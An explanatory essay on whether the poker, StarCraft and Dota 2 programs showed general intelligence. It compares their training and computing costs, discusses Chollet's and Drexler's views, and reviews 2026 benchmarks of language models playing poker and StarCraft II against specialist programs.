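General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason well across many unrelated tasks, including new ones. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have it. Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Few researchers claimed as much about poker, StarCraft or Dota 2, but many expected these games to require abilities that the four programs turned out to lack, or to have in an unexpected form.

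### What researchers expected

*The Challenge of Poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002), from the University of Alberta, lists what a world-class poker program would need, including bluffing, unpredictability and a model of each opponent that changes during play. Alberta's early programs followed this list. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes two of them, Loki and Poki, as combining hand-written betting rules with opponent modelling. The list was partly right, since Libratus and Pluribus do bluff and are hard to predict. But both abilities came from the equilibrium calculation, and the programs barely modelled individual opponents.

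Michael Buro, also at Alberta, made a similar list for real-time strategy games in 2003. It included planning against an adversary in real time and learning about opponents, and he remarked that people need only a few games to find an opponent's weakness. AlphaStar lacked this ability, since it learned nothing from one match to the next, but it still reached Grandmaster level. Three professionals later did better and better over 20 games against ROA-Star, a similar program.

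When DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016, it said that an agent would need to use memory, plan over long periods and adapt its plans to new information. AlphaStar's network has a memory. Its failure to build a detector against Lurkers suggests that it adapted inconsistently, and nobody has shown how far ahead it plans.

OpenAI expected Dota 2 to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy chooses a subgoal, such as taking a tower, and another works out the movements to achieve it. This division proved unnecessary. OpenAI Five uses a single policy that chooses one small action about seven times a second. Strong play may still involve something like subgoals, because decoders trained on the program's memory could predict some of its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

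In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecast was three to four years for a program that could win the World Series of Poker, and about six years for one that could beat the best StarCraft II players half the time using only video of the screen. The survey put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 45 years away, so the typical respondent evidently did not think these games required general intelligence.

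The poker forecast was about right, although Pluribus never played a tournament. AlphaStar did not meet the StarCraft condition, because it did not work from video and nobody showed that it could match the best players.

### Why narrow programs were enough

All four programs had one fixed goal, to win chips or games, so they never had to decide which goals were worth pursuing. This helped, but it cannot fully explain their success, because DORA also had a fixed score to maximize in Diplomacy and did no better than average in games with people.

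All four programs also trained in the game they would later play. A simulation of a factory leaves things out, but a computer's copy of poker or Dota 2 is the game itself, so training differed from the match only in how the opponent played. That difference mattered, as split-pushing showed. Some skills can still be learned in an imperfect simulation. OpenAI used Rapid, the system that trained OpenAI Five, to teach a robotic hand to turn a block in simulation, and the skill carried over to a physical hand.

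The programs needed very different amounts of practice and computing power. The figures for AlphaStar's processors and for how much its December 2018 version practised come from DeepMind.

| Program | Practice or training time | Computing | Human games used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | No figure in years of play | 25 million core hours in total, about 6 million for the blueprint | None |
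| Pluribus | 8 days for the blueprint | 12,400 core hours, about $144 | None |
| AlphaStar | 44 days; up to 200 years of play per agent in the December 2018 version | 32 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) for each of 12 learning agents | 971,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months, about 45,000 years of play | 800 petaflop/s-days | Only for varying the heroes' items |

A core hour is one processor core running for an hour. Li and colleagues give a total of over 15 million core hours for Libratus. A petaflop/s-day is a day at 10^15 operations a second, so OpenAI Five's training took about 7 × 10^22 operations. The two units do not convert neatly, and the totals cover different things.

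Pluribus shows that strong play does not always require a lot of computation in training, because a program can work out much of its strategy by searching during play. OpenAI Five did not search, so practice mattered much more. OpenAI credited its victory over OG mainly to the eightfold increase in training since its losses in August 2018. The final version won 99.9 percent of its games against the August version, though the older one had trained under earlier rules. Rerun became stronger with less training, so some of OpenAI Five's practice was unnecessary.

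Human replays mattered greatly for AlphaStar. They let it start from openings that people had spent years working out, so people had already done some of the reasoning the game demands. But replays can't explain the success of the other three programs, which learned without human games, as DeepNash and Ataraxos did in Stratego.

Scripted parts explain even less of these programs' success. OpenAI Five's hand-written rules and small pool of heroes removed some of the hardest planning, so it did not master the full game. But AlphaStar played all three races on the official servers without comparable scripts, and the poker programs played by the full rules.

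In the video games, the networks used memory instead of explicit reasoning about what the fog hid. The Stratego results suggest that this can work very well, though with some loss of strength, since Ataraxos was already strong before its designers added a belief network and search. However, a network that remembers an enemy's last position and defends the right tower may be making an inference that nobody programmed.

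All four programs had a fixed goal, an accurate simulator and enough computing power to use it. These three advantages were sufficient because the games reward beating opponents. Diplomacy offers them too, but self-play in that game could not teach a program how people cooperate.

### Skill bought with practice

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence unless we know how the system acquired it. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can master less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and experience.

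Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, stores a strategy for every situation in the game, so it never has to deal with a new one. It plays almost perfectly but, by Chollet's definition, shows hardly any intelligence.

OpenAI Five had to generalize, because no two games of Dota 2 are the same. Chollet called it brittle, since players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. One team did win ten games in a row against it, but his criticism overstates how well the public did, since people won fewer than one competitive game in a hundred.

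The amount of practice is harder to explain away. Someone who plays eight hours a day for ten years gets about 3.3 years of playing time, and OpenAI Five had roughly 13,500 times as much. In the 2016 survey, researchers also forecast when a program would beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players had. The median answer was more than fifteen years away, even though AlphaGo had already beaten a top professional after far more practice.

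A new Dota 2 player already has some relevant knowledge, such as that a wounded enemy will probably run away. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for both prior knowledge and experience, but nobody has measured either for a human player and OpenAI Five on a common scale, so the definition can't be used to score them against each other. It does support the narrower conclusion that beating OG after 45,000 years of practice is not in itself evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its algorithms needed amounts of experience that can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

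### Task-specific systems and general methods

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished learning from competence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The two go together in a person, but developers can train a system, stop its learning and use the result for one limited task. Drexler argued that very capable AI could consist of many such systems, which he called services, and a development process that produces new ones as people need them. The process would be general, but no individual system would need broad goals or knowledge.

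The four programs fit this description well. OpenAI switched off learning before the public played OpenAI Five. But in 2019 development still depended heavily on people, and the developers supplied much of whatever general intelligence winning at Dota 2 required. They designed the rewards, noticed that the one-on-one bot had never encountered an early magic wand, and transferred the network from one version of the game to the next.

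The opposing view is based more on the learning methods. When OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be highly general and have uses outside games. A learning method that succeeds in Dota 2 with little built-in knowledge of the game might succeed elsewhere, even if the trained network can only play that game.

The methods did transfer to other games and tasks. In *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) cite AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) went further, using one algorithm for chess, Go, hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game about hunting a hidden fugitive. The algorithm beat Slumbot at poker but was weaker than the best specialist programs at chess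 and Go. Proximal policy optimization, which trained OpenAI Five, also worked for controlling the robotic hand. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train language models to follow instructions.

The trained agents transferred much less than the methods did. AlphaStar needed a separate main agent for each StarCraft race. OpenAI Five kept its skills through rule changes and could play alongside people, but it did not reach professional level with extra heroes. There are no reports that learning Dota 2 helped its network learn any other game faster. OpenAI's hope therefore largely came true for the methods but not for the agents.

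Drexler's account now has to cover language models, since a single trained model can play many games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 of them on up to ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game. With these models, researchers can also test how well a general system plays games that narrow programs have mastered.

### Language models at the poker table

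The best available comparison with a specialist comes from two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard's program. Provost and colleagues gave each model a text description of the hand and no tools. Li and colleagues tested more models and also tried giving them written guidance, a setup they call PokerSkill. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/game), corrected for luck.

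| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Checking or folding every hand | −646 ± 33 | – |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | – |

The specialist program Slumbot lost 194 mbb/game to GTO Wizard's program, and the best unaided models lost about as much or slightly less. The four professionals who faced Libratus, with the same stacks of 200 big blinds, lost 147. GPT-5.5's unaided loss of 132 is close to theirs, but the opponents were different programs, and professionals would probably find weaknesses in GPT-5.5 that GTO Wizard's program does not search for.

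Provost and colleagues explain that this is because their program does not adjust to its opponents. It profits when a player chooses a losing action, but not when the player mixes good actions in the wrong proportions, like the B who never calls in the bluffing game. The models seemed to reason about one hand at a time rather than the whole range of hands they might hold. In the big blind, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know it held one whenever it reraised.

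The models also made mistakes that no poker solver would make. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three 4s, one in its hand and two on the table, but stated that it held a king and a queen and that the cards on the table had not helped it.

A model can also state a belief about hidden cards but fail to act on it. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including Kuhn poker. At each decision, they asked the model for its action and, separately, for its probabilities about the opponent's hidden state. The models put 39 to 53 percent of their probability on an action that was best given their own stated belief, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance. The two questions described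 the opponent differently, which may account for some of the mismatch. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.5 or its successors.

Newer models have mostly played each other. In the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, with poker results up to October 8, 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first of 28 models with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. The confidence intervals of all three overlap, and by these ratings GPT-6 Astra should win about 54 percent of its 100-hand matches against GPT-5.5. Luck decides many matches of this length, so a model that wins only slightly more matches than its opponent could still win far more chips. The three models with the highest overall ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, have no poker results. How far the newest models still trail a specialist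 program is therefore unknown.

A model can be general in the sense of playing every game and still be very uneven, because being good at one game does not reliably make it good at another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models from February 2026 play 900,000 hands of poker without tools. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best at chess but lost 152 mbb/game at poker, while GPT-5.2 won 466 mbb/game at poker and came fourth at chess. In the later ranking, GPT-5.6 Luna came 33rd of 39 overall but seventh at poker.

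The *Game Arena* matches also gave models a chance to exploit a particular opponent, which the four programs did not do. Before each hand, a model saw every earlier hand of the match, including the cards the opponent had folded, and it was instructed to depart from equilibrium play only to exploit the opponent. Models seem to vary in how well they use such information. *Poker Arena* (2026) tested persistent memory in seven models and found that it helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. Its main results are tentative because they come from only 1,000 hands of tournament play.

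### Play with rules, solvers and written code

PokerSkill cut the models' losses by about half or more, but the models don't deserve all the credit. Experienced players among the authors wrote its rules, which cover about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. An ordinary program reads the cards, works out which rules apply and limits the model to reasonable actions. Li and colleagues call the method solver-free because no solver runs during play. But the rules include tables of how often to play each starting hand, and the experts who wrote them had learned partly from solvers. The result shows that a language model can apply expert advice well, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out that advice itself.

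Other systems leave the equilibrium calculation to a solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) trains a model to call a poker solver, which returns recommended actions, chances of winning and ranges. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), the language model only reads a description of the game and suggests features for grouping similar hands, and a solver then computes the strategy. In two late-hand situations from no-limit hold'em, this cut exploitability by up to 62 percent compared with grouping hands by their average strength. For Libratus, human specialists did this task of choosing a good simplification.

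Models can also write the specialist program themselves. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker bots and improve them over five rounds, then ran six-player tournaments between the bots. Claude 4 Sonnet's bot did best. That model dates from 2025, and the bots played only each other, so the result doesn't show whether a current model could write a program as strong as Pluribus. If one could, a general system would be doing the developers' part of Drexler's process.

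Specialized programs remain much cheaper to run at poker. Provost and colleagues took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4, or nearly eight minutes a hand. This cost $1,915, about 13 times as much as computing Pluribus's entire blueprint strategy.

### Language models in StarCraft II

The evidence from StarCraft II is much more limited. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models, which are small by current standards, in Terran games on one flat map against the game's built-in opponents. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to predict what the player would see five seconds after a proposed action. A second model proposed an action and, given the prediction, kept or changed it. In one example, it dropped a proposed building that would have used up its minerals and trained a worker instead.

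This check raised the win rate by 30 percentage points against the "Hard" opponent, 15 against "Harder" and 30 against "VeryHard". The trained model predicted the player's own side well, with the error in the mineral count falling from 0.49 to 0.19, where 0 is perfect. Its predictions for the enemy were worse, and for enemy positions they were slightly less accurate than assuming that nothing would change in five seconds.

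Beating StarCraft's built-in opponents is a low standard. In DeepMind's tests, even the "Elite" bot rated far below a version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation. Nobody appears to have published a match between a leading 2026 language model and a strong StarCraft player, or between such a model and a program like ROA-Star. A model that thinks for minutes over a poker hand could not directly control an army in a game where AlphaStar could take several actions a second. But it might give occasional orders to a faster program, or write such a program before the match.
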